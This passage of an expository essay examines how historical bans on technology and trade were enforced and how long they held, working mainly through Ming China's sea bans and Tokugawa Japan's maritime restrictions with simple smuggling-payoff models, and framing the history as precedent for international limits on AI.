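# How past bans on technologies and trade were enforced, and how long restraint has lasted

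## What a technology restriction is and what it means for one to hold

States have often forbidden people to make, sell or use something useful or profitable. Chinese emperors closed the coast to private traders, Britain tried to keep its textile machines at home, and in the twentieth century governments signed treaties on battleships, nuclear weapons and the gases that destroy ozone. How consistently did states enforce these bans, and for how long? The question has drawn new interest because people who propose international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) look to the older cases as precedents. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for example, reviews treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate.

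### Restriction, restraint and enforcement

A restriction is an official rule against making, using, selling or spreading a technology or good, or against a trade, such as the slave trade. A ruler, a parliament or a group of states may impose one.

Restraint means not pursuing a technology one could pursue, whether or not a rule forbids it. According to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War, although no formal agreement required it. A restriction can also fail to produce restraint, as when smugglers evade a trade ban.

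Restraint is hard to count. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common it is, because weapons that nobody built tend to be remembered only as footnotes. It is also hard to tell why a government dropped a project. It may have feared the risks, run short of money or decided that the technology would never work. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects only cases where someone expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up out of concern for harms that would not directly affect them. Much nuclear restraint would not qualify, since a state that holds back for fear of retaliation is protecting itself.

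Enforcement is what a state or group of states does to detect and punish violations of a restriction. It includes customs searches, naval patrols, inspections, fines and sanctions. Enforcement is separate from obedience, since people may obey an unenforced law because they have no wish to break it, or break a heavily enforced one because the profits are high.

### Whom a restriction binds

A domestic ban applies to a ruler's own subjects. The ruler writes the rule, employs the officials who search ships and workshops, and can fine, jail or execute offenders. China's sea bans and Tokugawa Japan's trade restrictions were domestic bans. They are good evidence of how enforcement works inside a state, such as whether local officials carry out orders from the capital, but they do not show how rivals restrain each other. Neither the emperor nor the shogun needed a rival to promise equal restraint.

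An export control withholds a technology from rivals. It binds the state's own merchants and engineers, but its target is a foreign buyer who never agreed to it and has a strong incentive to smuggle the technology or build a substitute. The state can punish sellers within its reach but usually cannot punish the buyer. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes the usual tools: lists of controlled goods, licences for each transfer, buyers' promises about use, audits, and penalties for violators. A state that controls an essential part of the supply can extend its controls beyond its borders. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made in other countries. Lamberth and Scharre explain that it could do so because the foreign factories relied on American equipment.

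A treaty binds the states that consent to it. No outside actor can force a state to keep an arms control agreement, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Each complies while the others do, and each can respond to a violation with one of its own. The need for consent also affects what the rules require, because governments negotiating limits on themselves can make those limits lenient enough to be sure of meeting them, as Raustiala observes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000).

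Some cases mix these forms. Britain's ban on the slave trade began with its own subjects and grew to include treaties with other states. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an agreement among states, but it also works to withhold a technology, because five members may keep nuclear weapons and all the others give them up.

### What a restriction forbids

Restrictions can apply at any stage in the life of a technology:

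- Development. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members even to develop germ weapons.
- Possession. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel land mines requires members to destroy their stockpiles.
- Quantity. New START, signed in 2010, let the United States and Russia keep long-range nuclear weapons up to a fixed number.
- Sale. British law once stopped manufacturers from selling textile machines abroad.
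- Use. A protocol of 1995 forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people. Other military lasers remain legal.

The stage a restriction covers determines what an enforcer has to look for, and when. Inspectors can count missiles in peacetime, but a rule on how armies may use a weapon is mainly tested in war. The exact wording matters too. Before the First World War, states had outlawed only poison gas released by projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack used canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable.

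### Years on paper, compliance and effect

People who call a ban a success may have any of three measures in mind.

The simplest measure is the number of years a restriction is formally in force, from the day it takes effect until it expires or someone repeals it. Sources can disagree even on this. Maas gives Tokugawa Japan's ban on firearms 250 years, while the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives Japan's gun ban a century in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*. It can also be unclear whether a treaty still binds a particular state. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, but Finke notes that many other members do not recognise its departure. Iran had not decided whether to leave as of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

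Compliance is the extent to which the people or states under a rule follow it while it is in force. The concept is clear, but compliance may be hard to measure, especially where violators hide what they do.

A ban's effect on a technology's spread is the difference between how far and fast the technology spread and how far and fast it would have spread without the ban. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, so any estimate involves some guesswork. A ban may also change the conduct of everyone it binds but have little effect on the technology's spread, for example if foreigners outside its reach invent the same machine independently.

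A restriction holds for as long as it limits behaviour, even if it stays on paper for longer. Its durability is how long it holds. Erosion happens when a restriction loses its effect through evasion, exemptions or lax enforcement while still formally in force. Britain's bans on exporting machines eroded in this way. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), smugglers frequently took machines, blueprints and skilled workers out of the country from the 1780s onwards. Britain repealed the bans only in the 1840s.

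An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. A kingdom has fifty workshops that build an improved glass furnace, and a new law forbids them to sell it abroad. For twenty years customs officers search every ship and all fifty workshops obey. Then the officers start taking bribes, and only ten workshops obey for the next eighty years, until the kingdom repeals the law. The law was formally in force for 100 years. Average compliance was 36 per cent (twenty years at 100 per cent and eighty at 20 per cent). If foreign glassmakers would have bought their first furnace in year five without the law, but got one in year twenty-one, the law delayed the spread by sixteen years.

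Now suppose that the officers stay honest and one workshop smuggles out a single furnace in year six. The other forty-nine obey for the whole century, so compliance never falls below 98 per cent. But if foreign craftsmen can copy the furnace, the law has delayed its spread abroad by only one year. The effect of a trade ban follows compliance much more closely, because each smuggled cargo adds only one cargo to the total.

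Compliance and effect also diverge in real cases. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Raustiala writes that compliance was nearly perfect and the quotas changed almost nothing. Even that compliance now looks doubtful, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have gone well over its quotas. Speed limits, by contrast, seem to slow traffic down even though most drivers exceed them. When the US state of Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. Most of the fast drivers came from other states, perhaps attracted by the new rule, so the figures do not isolate the effect on Montana's own residents.

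Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can score high or low on either. Meyer defines effectiveness as the change in a state's behaviour that would not have happened without the law. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases measured cuts against emissions in 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions when it ratified, for reasons unconnected with the treaty. Meyer worries more about the opposite mistake, in which critics see violations and conclude that the law did nothing. A government may join a treaty knowing that it will fall short at first, because its supporters at home want the pressure to improve.

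The effect of a treaty is hard to measure, even for one that scholars have studied as closely as the NPT. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reports that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is an impressive record of compliance, but Raustiala points out that the treaty only asks many members to keep doing without weapons they weren't developing anyway. Statistical work has not settled the question, and the thirteen quantitative studies described in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reach different results.

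Putnam (2019) argues that some researchers have over-corrected by concluding that compliance is not worth measuring, and that this makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. The historical cases support this argument, because seizures, prosecutions and inspection reports are direct evidence of who obeyed a ban and who did not. Without them, there is little basis for estimating the ban's effect.

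### Conditions that help a ban hold or wear it down

Six conditions matter in most of the cases: the gain from evasion, the enforcers' own interests, detection, punishment, ways out, and demand for the thing banned. A rough sum connects several of them. The gain from evasion, G, is what a violator expects to earn by breaking a restriction, before counting the risk of punishment. If p is the chance of getting caught and F is the cost of the punishment, then breaking the rule pays when

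G > p × F.

A smuggler who expects to earn 100 pieces of silver from a cargo and faces a penalty worth 500 will profit on average if the chance of capture is below one in five.

Strong demand raises G, because buyers pay more for what they cannot get legally. Better detection raises p and harsher punishment raises F, but only if officials enforce the rules. Officials who share in the profits of smuggling have reason to ignore it, and a government may excuse an ally for a violation it would punish in an enemy. Ways out, such as exemptions, licences and withdrawal clauses (treaty provisions that let a party leave, usually after a period of notice), allow someone to do what is otherwise forbidden without breaking any rule.

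Weighing gains against losses does not fully explain why states obey a restriction. Raustiala sets theories based on that calculation beside others in which states come to accept a norm as their own, or in which domestic politics decides what a government does. The calculation does fit one pattern that Lamberth and Scharre find in the history of arms control, which has succeeded most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. That pattern also makes success hard to interpret, because we can learn little about the strength of enforcement from a ban that states had little desire to break.

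### The main cases

Treaty dates start from signature, and a dash with no end date means the restriction is still in force as of late 2026. The membership figures for the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol come from Finke.

| Case | Dates | Whom it bound | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China's sea bans | 1371–1567 | Chinese subjects | Private trade overseas |
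| Tokugawa Japan's trade restrictions | 1630s–1850s | Japanese subjects, and foreign merchants in Japan | Travel abroad and most foreign trade |
| British bans on exporting machines and skills | 18th century–1840s | British subjects, to withhold technology from rivals | Sale of machines abroad, emigration of skilled workers |
| British ban on the slave trade | 1807– | British subjects, later other states by treaty | Trade in enslaved people |
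| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922–1936 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Number and size of warships |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968– | 190 states | Spread of nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972– | 189 states | Development and possession of germ weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Defences against long-range missiles |
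| Montreal Protocol | 1987– | 197 states | Production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993– | Nearly all states | Development, possession and use of chemical weapons |
| New START | 2010–2026 | United States and Russia | Number of long-range nuclear weapons |
| US chip controls on China | 2022– | American firms, and foreign firms using American equipment | Sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

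## How smuggling wore down China's sea bans

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, banned private sea trade for most of that time. Its founder, the Hongwu emperor, decreed the ban in 1371, and it formally lasted 196 years, until a successor relaxed it in 1567. Smuggling had eroded it long before then because coastal officials tolerated the trade or shared in the profits. When the court finally cracked down in the mid-sixteenth century, pirate attacks rose steeply.

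### What the ban forbade and what it left open

According to Ivy Maria Lim in the Journal of the British Association for Chinese Studies (2013), Hongwu wanted to secure the coast by limiting private contact with foreigners and to give the state a monopoly over imports such as spices and silver. He banned his subjects from sailing abroad to trade. Exporting weapons or trafficking people overseas carried the death penalty. From the 1520s, edicts also made building a double-masted ship punishable by death or military exile.

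The legal alternative was the tribute trade. A foreign ruler who acknowledged the emperor's supremacy received half of a certificate, and Chinese officials kept the other half. When the ruler's envoys arrived, officials at the port matched the two. Japanese missions landed at Ningbo, those from the Ryukyu islands at Quanzhou, and those from Southeast Asia at Guangzhou. The envoys presented gifts and received more valuable ones in return. Merchants travelling with them then had three to five days to sell their remaining goods through state-appointed brokers. The court limited how often each country could come and with how many ships, so the tribute trade always fell far short of demand.

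The army did most of the enforcing. By the 1380s the coast had 450 garrisons and 100,000 soldiers. The government also moved people away from the sea. In 1372 a commander forced boat-dwelling families in Zhejiang province into military service and settled them in the garrisons. In Fujian, officials gave offshore communities three days to move inland, and many people died trying to cross the water on doors and beds. The clearances left islands empty and unpatrolled, and smugglers later used them as bases.

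### The end of Zheng He's voyages

The Ming ban on private trade was separate from the decision to end the state's own ocean expeditions. Between 1405 and 1433, the court eunuch Zheng He led seven voyages to Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean. According to Po's *Shaping the Blue Dragon*, the first fleet had 317 vessels and nearly 28,000 men. Private trade was illegal throughout these years, and the voyages gave the emperor a reason to enforce the ban, since it protected his monopoly.

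In *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, Siu (2023) attributes the end of the expeditions to a struggle over money. The Yongle emperor paid for the fleets from treasuries he shared with the civil officials, but his eunuchs controlled the income and the officials had no say over it. In 1421, after fire destroyed three new palace halls, the emperor invited criticism of his policies, and the officials attacked the voyages. He suspended them, and the two sides fought over the voyages until 1435, when an eight-year-old became emperor and the officials ended them for good.

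Private trade became easier after the imperial expeditions ended. In 1431, an emperor planning a new expedition refused a request from the people of Zhejiang to fish in coastal waters. In 1437, with the expeditions over, the court granted a similar request from a neighbouring region, and fishing became a cover for overseas trade. The government broke up its remaining large ships after 1474, but private merchants carried on trading, as Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages* notes. Kevin Kelly's figure of three centuries for a Ming ban on ships is therefore a poor estimate of how long Chinese merchants stayed out of overseas trade.

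### Why coastal officials let the trade continue

The court reissued the ban several times after pirates and rebels besieged Guangzhou in 1449, but the people who had to enforce it often had reasons not to. Most smuggling cases in the official record between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers. A Korean shipwrecked in China in the later fifteenth century found merchants openly selling foreign goods in the coastal cities.

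Some officials wanted the revenue for their provinces. In 1509 the authorities in Guangdong won permission to tax foreign merchants who came outside the tribute system. The court withdrew the permission in 1514, restored it in 1517, and closed the port again after fighting with the Portuguese in 1521. In 1530 a senior official, Lin Fu, persuaded the emperor to reopen it, arguing that customs duties would pay for defence and that ordinary people would prosper. A local agreement of 1554 let the Portuguese trade at Guangzhou for a 20 per cent duty, and they settled at nearby Macao for an annual rent of 500 taels (ounces) of silver. Lim describes the ban as having almost no force in Guangdong even before these later concessions.

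Elsewhere, private profit mattered more. Wealthy families in Fujian and Zhejiang financed smugglers and used retired officials to protect them. In 1547 the court sent Zhu Wan, who had authority over both provinces, to suppress the trade. He found many battalions at less than half strength, too few patrol boats, and in one case soldiers who had gone unpaid for twenty months. He attacked the smugglers and blamed their patrons, whom he called "pirates in gowns and caps". The families used their influence to have him removed from office.

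Meanwhile, smuggling was becoming more profitable. In 1523, after two rival Japanese missions fought at Ningbo, the court suspended the tribute trade with Japan. Miners found rich silver deposits in Japan in the 1530s, when China was short of silver for money. Japanese buyers wanted Chinese silk, but there was no legal trade route between the two countries. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, names the ban and the shortage of money as the main causes of the growth of Chinese piracy.

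### The smuggler's calculation

Enforcement had to be very good to stop this trade. In an invented example, a merchant buys a cargo for 100 pieces of silver and can sell it abroad for 300. If a patrol catches the ship, the merchant loses the cargo and pays a fine of 200.

A successful voyage earns 200. A failed one costs 300, made up of the 100 spent on the cargo and the fine. With p again as the chance of capture, the average profit is

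(1 − p) × 200 − p × 300 = 200 − 500p.

This is positive as long as p is below 0.4, so smuggling pays until patrols catch 40 per cent of voyages.

Now suppose that scarcity lifts the sale price to 500. A successful voyage earns 400 and a failed one still costs 300. The average profit is 400 − 700p, and smuggling pays until patrols catch about 57 per cent of voyages. For any cost C, sale price S and fine F, the threshold is

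p = (S − C) / (S + F).

Stricter enforcement can cause the scarcity. Suppose patrols catch 30 per cent of voyages, the price is 300, and smugglers make an average of 50 per voyage. The government then doubles its fleet and catches 50 per cent. At the old price, smugglers would lose an average of 50 per voyage, so some give up, fewer goods get through, and buyers bid against each other. If the price reaches 500, the remaining smugglers again make an average of 50 per voyage.

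The ban still reduces trade, but how much depends on how badly buyers want silk. If they can easily do without it, the price will barely rise and many smugglers will quit, but if they badly want it, most of the trade will survive at a higher price.

Real penalties were often far worse than a fine of 200. Around 1550 the government organised coastal households into groups of ten, and if it caught one member smuggling, it could execute all ten households. At a price of 300, a penalty equivalent to 5,000 would make smuggling unprofitable at a capture rate of only 4 per cent. But collective punishment has mixed effects on detection, because it gives neighbours a strong reason to stop a smuggler before the voyage and an equally strong reason to keep quiet afterwards.

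The calculation also leaves out violence. Merchants who already face death for trading have less to lose by robbing, and those the coastguard keeps from landing cannot buy cargo.

### The crackdown and the rise in pirate attacks

In 1548 and 1549, the government sank more than 1,200 illegal boats and killed hundreds of smugglers. Coastal forces then stopped merchants from landing. Recorded pirate attacks had averaged about one a year for nearly two centuries, but they rose to more than thirty a year between 1550 and 1567. In 1555, the worst year, raiders crossed the lower Yangzi region almost at will and threatened Nanjing.

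Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested whether the crackdown caused the surge. They used the dynasty's official chronicle to count attacks in each of China's 33 coastal prefectures (districts larger than a county but smaller than a province) for every year from 1371 to 1640. If merchants turned to piracy because they had lost their trade, attacks should have risen most in the prefectures with the most trade potential. Silk was the export foreigners wanted most, so Kung and Ma used silk production as a proxy for that potential. They classed eleven prefectures as silk centres because each had a government silk bureau.

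The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in attacks in the silk centres with the change elsewhere. In an invented example, attacks rise from 0.1 to 1.8 a year in a typical silk centre and from 0.1 to 0.5 in a typical prefecture without silk. The increases are 1.7 and 0.4, so the difference between them is 1.3. Kung and Ma's actual estimate is 1.308, which means that after 1550 yearly attacks rose by about 1.3 more in each silk centre than in other prefectures. They describe the rise as 1.3 times greater, but the estimate is a difference in counts, not a ratio. After 1567 the estimate fell by 1.307, which returned the gap between silk centres and other prefectures to about its level before 1550.

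Silk centres might have differed from other places in other ways, such as being richer or having more people who knew how to sail. Kung and Ma therefore made a second estimate using soil, which does not depend on government policy or seafaring skill. Silkworms eat mulberry leaves, which spoil quickly, so silk producers needed mulberry trees nearby. On the Chinese coast, these trees grow best in loamy soil. When Kung and Ma used the share of loamy land to predict where silk was produced, the effect roughly doubled, to between 2.6 and 3.1 attacks a year. Loamy soil also suits wheat and other crops, so they controlled for farmland quality and grain taxes.

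The result also held with old trading ports or the size of the urban population in place of silk, and with a separate list of attacks compiled in 1934. It held, too, for 1522–1572 alone. Japan was in civil war and European trade was expanding throughout that period, so neither can easily explain a sudden rise in attacks around 1550.

This is good evidence that the surge was connected to trade, but weaker evidence that the ban alone caused it. Silk was also worth stealing, so anything that made piracy easier around 1550 would have hit the silk centres hardest. For example, the garrisons were in decay by then, although the study controls for their number. The crackdown is also hard to date precisely, because the court had been issuing harsher edicts since the 1520s and the largest raids on smugglers came just before 1550.

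The study also measures only differences between prefectures. Its method removes any change that affected every prefecture equally, so it cannot be used to estimate how many attacks along the whole coast the ban caused. Because it counts attacks rather than cargoes, it does not show whether the crackdown reduced smuggling.

Guangdong shows how hard it is to separate the causes of the raids. By one count, it had 38 raids during the Jiajing emperor's reign (1522–1566), compared with 172 in Zhejiang and 128 in Fujian. Kung and Ma point out that Guangdong's coast produced less silk and had fewer towns. Lim gives more weight to the province's tolerance of foreign trade, and both explanations may be right.

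### Who the pirates were

Ming officials called the raiders *wokou* ("dwarf bandits"), a term for Japanese pirates, but most of them were Chinese. The official chronicle suggests that more than 80 per cent were, and a writer of the time put the Japanese at several thousand out of several tens of thousands. Their most powerful leader, Wang Zhi, was a merchant from the inland region of Anhui who lived mainly in western Japan. He said the attacks would stop if the government reopened the ports of Zhejiang and allowed trade with Japan.

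Historians have disagreed about how to interpret the raids. Chinese scholars of the 1930s to 1960s mostly treated them as a Japanese invasion, while Japanese scholars blamed the failure of the tribute trade. From the 1980s a group of historians in China argued that the raiders were merchants resisting the ban, and some described the conflict as a class struggle between early capitalism and a feudal state. Chen (2018) describes coastal people whose activities governments permitted at some times and outlawed at others. *Peripheral No More* (Correa 2026), a survey of Western research on the crisis, finds that some recent historians doubt whether "piracy" is the right word.

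Many people at the time also saw traders and pirates as the same group. Tang Shu, an official from Zhejiang, wrote that "when trade was prohibited, the traders turned to piracy". Some raids had other causes. Some accounts blame Chinese merchants and their wealthy patrons for refusing to pay debts to Japanese traders, who had no court to turn to and took the money by force. Some people joined the raiders because they were poor.

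Conservatives at court argued instead that piracy had grown because officials had stopped enforcing the ban, and that opening the ports would let foreigners buy weapons and let merchants dodge taxes. Their argument had some basis, since the coast had been peaceful for much of the period before the 1520s. But officials had tolerated smuggling for a good part of that time, so the peace does not show that strict enforcement worked.

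### The licensed opening of 1567

The Jiajing emperor refused to overturn what he regarded as the law of his ancestors. He died in early 1567, and his successor soon approved a request from the governor of Fujian to open the coast. Chinese merchants could now buy a licence and sail to most foreign countries, though trade with Japan remained illegal. They had to use a single Fujian port, Yuegang, which had been one of the most notorious smuggling centres. From 1572 the government taxed ships and merchants there.

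The opening replaced a general ban with regulation, which made smuggling less attractive. If a licence and taxes come to 40 on the earlier example of a cargo that costs 100 and sells for 300, an honest merchant earns 160. A successful smuggler earns 200, only 40 more, while one who is caught still loses the 300 sale and pays a fine of 200. Smuggling is therefore the better choice only if the chance of capture is below 8 per cent (40 divided by 500). The government could get far more compliance from the same patrols, and it also collected revenue. Trade with Japan remained banned, so the old incentive to smuggle persisted there.

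Pirate attacks fell sharply and stayed low until the end of the dynasty, although the licensing system broke down by the 1620s. Kung and Ma credit legalisation, but Lim argues that the court opened the port only after its armies had brought the crisis under control. The commander Hu Zongxian had destroyed the main pirate bands in Zhejiang, partly by luring Wang Zhi into surrender with hopes of legal trade, and the province was largely secure by 1565. Smaller bands kept raiding Fujian into the 1570s. The military campaigns probably explain much of the initial fall. Legal trade better explains why the attacks did not return, since defeated smugglers or their successors no longer had the same reason to take up arms.

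### The Qing coastal evacuation

The Ming bans also militarised the coast, according to *Sealords Live in Vain* (Ho, 2011), and the effect outlasted them. According to Wan Biao, a Ming observer from Ningbo, smugglers at first sailed alone, then began preying on each other and joined fleets of fifty to a hundred ships under strong leaders. Ho argues that the bans in this way favoured first a confederation of armed smugglers and later a single family. By the end of the dynasty, Zheng Zhilong, a smuggler and pirate from Fujian, dominated the region's sea trade. When the Manchus conquered China and founded the Qing dynasty, his son Zheng Chenggong, whom Europeans called Koxinga, led the resistance from the sea.

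The Qing responded in 1661 with a much more drastic restriction, removing the people who could supply ships instead of trying to catch the ships. Troops drove coastal residents inland behind a boundary and burned the towns they left, so that the Zheng forces would find no food, goods or recruits on the shore. Ho describes a thousand miles of coast in ruins. The campaign and the war around it killed hundreds of thousands of people and uprooted hundreds of thousands more. The state also lost the land tax from the abandoned fields.

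Even the evacuation did not defeat the Zheng family quickly. Koxinga seized Taiwan from the Dutch and died in 1662, and his son and grandson held the island until a Qing fleet conquered it in 1683. The evacuation probably made it harder for the family to get supplies, but its separate effect is difficult to judge because the Qing were also fighting them on land and at sea. Po notes that illicit markets survived the sea bans of both dynasties.

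The Qing then ended the evacuation, which had been aimed at one enemy. With that enemy gone, the policy only reduced tax revenue and kept the coast empty. Hongwu, by contrast, had meant the Ming ban to be permanent, and his successors found it hard to repeal even when many of their officials thought it was causing the trouble it was supposed to prevent. *International Society after 'The Transformation from Civilized to Barbarian'* (Iwai 2012) describes how a system of regional customs offices replaced the early Qing restrictions on merchants. Chinese merchants could sail legally again, and those bound for Nagasaki now had to deal with Japan's own restrictions on foreign trade.

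## How Tokugawa Japan kept its trade restrictions for two centuries

From the 1630s to the 1850s, Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to sail abroad, with a few exceptions, and admitted foreign traders only at closely controlled places. The Tokugawa family governed as shoguns (military rulers) from Edo, now Tokyo, while regional lords called daimyo ran their own domains under them. The restrictions lasted slightly longer than the Ming ban on private sea trade and eroded much less. Some trade stayed legal, and many of the people who had to enforce the rules profited from it. The restrictions ended when foreign warships arrived that Japan could not turn away.

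### The edicts of 1633–1639

The shogun's senior councillors issued the rules as five sets of orders to the governors of Nagasaki, a port in the far south-west. Vaporis (2012) translates two of them in *Regulating Foreign Relations*. The order of 1635 barred Japanese ships and people from going abroad. Anyone who left in secret or came home after living overseas faced death. Officials had to search every arriving ship for Christians, and an informer who revealed the hiding place of a high-ranking priest earned 100 pieces of silver.

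Much of the 1635 order dealt with ordinary commerce. Once buyers and sellers had agreed on a price for raw silk, the governors divided the silk among merchants from five cities, so that merchants from a single city could not buy up a cargo. Samurai could not buy directly from Chinese merchants. Foreign ships had to depart by a fixed date and could not leave unsold goods in storage.

In 1639 the shogunate (the shogun's government) expelled the Portuguese, whom it accused of smuggling in missionaries. It ordered officials to destroy any Portuguese ship that still came and behead everyone aboard. A 1605 rule already limited Japanese ships to a capacity of 500 koku, or roughly 75 tons, which was too small for ocean trade.

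According to Vaporis, the shogunate restricted trade because it saw Catholic missionaries and their supporters as a political threat, wanted control of foreign trade, and feared that hostile lords would buy European guns. It still wanted imports, so it expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch promised to make up the lost trade. In 1641 it moved the Dutch to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

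### Why historians speak of "four portals"

Older accounts call this policy *sakoku*, or "closed country", but the officials of the 1630s did not use the word. According to Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, it entered Japanese in 1801 as the translation of a Dutch term. An essay from the Association for Asian Studies explains that officials then used it as the name for a sacred ancestral policy, when foreign ships were starting to test the rules.

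Arano prefers *kaikin*, "maritime restrictions", a term the Japanese borrowed from the Chinese name for the sea bans. He describes four portals. Chinese and Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki. The lord of Tsushima, an island off the south-west coast, handled relations with Korea. The lord of Satsuma, in southern Kyushu, handled relations with the kingdom of Ryukyu (now Okinawa), and the lord of Matsumae handled those with the Ainu people in the north. More than 500 Japanese lived at a trading compound in the Korean port of Busan at any given time. Arano concludes that the travel ban applied only to the seas under the Nagasaki governors, chiefly the routes to Southeast Asia.

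Trade figures are also evidence against the idea that Japan was closed. Cullen (2017), in *The Nagasaki Trade of the Tokugawa Era*, measures trade in kanme, each worth 3.75 kilograms of silver. Recorded Chinese and Dutch exports from Nagasaki averaged 16,634 kanme a year in 1645–1654 and 24,551 in 1655–1661, peaking at 36,982 in 1661. Too few records survive to compare these figures with trade before the edicts, but trade was clearly growing a generation after the country had supposedly closed. It shrank later, mainly because Japan ran short of silver and then copper to pay with. Cullen also warns against overstating the importance of the four portals, since the Korean trade was always far smaller than Nagasaki's and the northern trade was largely domestic.

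### How the shogunate enforced the rules

The small number of entry points made supervision easier. Guards watched the only bridge to Dejima day and night. Chinese merchants could at first lodge anywhere in Nagasaki, but from 1689 they had to live in a walled compound with four watchtowers. The compound held more than two thousand people each year. When Chinese ships were loading, officials closed the nearby streets and sometimes made the Chinese strip naked before boarding.

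The shogunate also gave the main participants a reason to protect the system. The lords of Tsushima, Satsuma and Matsumae each had exclusive rights to deal with one foreign people, and in return owed the shogun military service. The Dutch had the European trade to themselves. When the English sent a ship in 1673 to ask to resume trade, the Dutch tried to turn the Japanese against them, and the shogunate refused. Nagasaki depended on the trade so heavily that officials and their dependants made up about a third of its population.

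Lords who disobeyed the shogunate risked much more than the loss of a cargo. It could remove a lord from his position, as it did with the lord of Karatsu after he failed to prevent a great peasant uprising in 1637–1638. From 1635 it also required lords to spend alternate years in Edo. In *Displaying Authority*, Lauro (2012) considers this system the most influential and longest-lived of the shogunate's controls over them. The lord of Tsushima ran an unauthorised trade with Korea alongside his legal one, but he took great care to hide it.

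Powerful local families in Japan had less protection than the smugglers' patrons in Ming China, who had got an imperial commissioner removed. The Suetsugu family held the post of shogunal intendant at Nagasaki for four generations, built up a fortune in trade and formed a partnership with the Zheng family of Taiwan. Romans (2022) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Suetsugu Maritime Dynasty of Tokugawa Japan* how the shogunate came to fear that these ties would drag Japan into a Chinese war. In 1676 it arrested the head of the family, confiscated his fortune and banished him.

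Officials pursued smuggled goods inland as well. By 1714 merchants selling Chinese wares had to say where and from whom they had bought them. In the port of Kokura only one merchant had a licence to buy Chinese goods, and he could buy from only one of four approved Nagasaki houses. Inspectors in Osaka seized 2,000 pieces of smuggled loincloth and 3,000 Persian fabrics in 1718. Because of these checks, a smuggler who got past the coastguard could still fail to find a buyer.

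### Why a legal outlet can reduce smuggling

Buyers who can get Chinese silk legally will pay less for smuggled silk, so a legal outlet lowers the gain from evasion. It also gives traders something to lose. If V is the value of the future legal trade that a smuggler forfeits when caught, smuggling pays only when

G > p × (F + V).

Suppose a smuggled cargo would earn a merchant 150 and the fine is 200. Smuggling pays on average as long as the chance of capture is below 75 per cent. If a captured merchant would also lose a trading licence worth 1,000 in future profits, smuggling pays only when the chance is below 12.5 per cent.

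Nagasaki introduced licences of this kind for Chinese ships in 1715. The governors gave them only to merchants already in the trade and turned away any ship without one. About fifty merchants who had traded in earlier years were not in port when the governors handed out the licences, so they had no licence to forfeit.

An outlet that is too small loses much of this benefit, as happened in Nagasaki thirty years earlier. In 1685 the shogunate capped yearly trade at 6,000 kanme for the Chinese and about 3,000 for the Dutch, in order to save silver. China's Qing government had just lifted its own ban on sea trade, so far more ships came. *Changes in the Nagasaki Governorship System, 1680–1690* (Suzuki 2007) reports that 24 Chinese ships arrived in 1684 and all of them traded, that 73 arrived in 1685 and 12 had to leave without trading, and that officials sent away 77 in 1688. Merchants who had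 paid for the voyage and faced mounting debts sold their goods cheaply to Japanese smugglers, and illegal trade spread through the waters around Nagasaki. Because the cap and the rush of ships came almost together, we can't tell how much smuggling the cap alone would have caused.

### The smuggling case of 1686

On the evening of 24 January 1686, four Japanese men boarded a Chinese ship in Nagasaki bay and bought raw silk and silk cloth from a trader named Zhou Siguan. A patrol boat caught them loading the silk. Three weeks later the governor, Miyagi Kenmotsu, had the four men and ten others executed.

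His superiors in Edo objected to how he had handled the case, writing that it involved foreigners and that it was unfair to punish only the Japanese. In future, governors had to consult Edo before sentencing more than five people to death, unless the case was urgent. About three months later, the shogunate decided to station two governors in Nagasaki instead of one, with a third in Edo, so that they could watch each other. Miyagi lost his post after he returned to Edo that November. The shogunate went on to add a new guard post at the mouth of the bay, a limit of seventy Chinese ships a year and the walled Chinese compound by 1689.

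These reforms did not end corruption. In 1698 investigators uncovered a smuggling ring that included a guard from the Chinese compound and three of the governor's own men. The authorities executed thirteen people, and the governor's chief retainer killed himself. The shogunate dismissed the governor and added a fourth governorship the next year. Officials at Nagasaki gave in to the same temptations as those on the Ming coast, but they worked in one city, and the shogunate could replace them quickly.

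### How much trade escaped control

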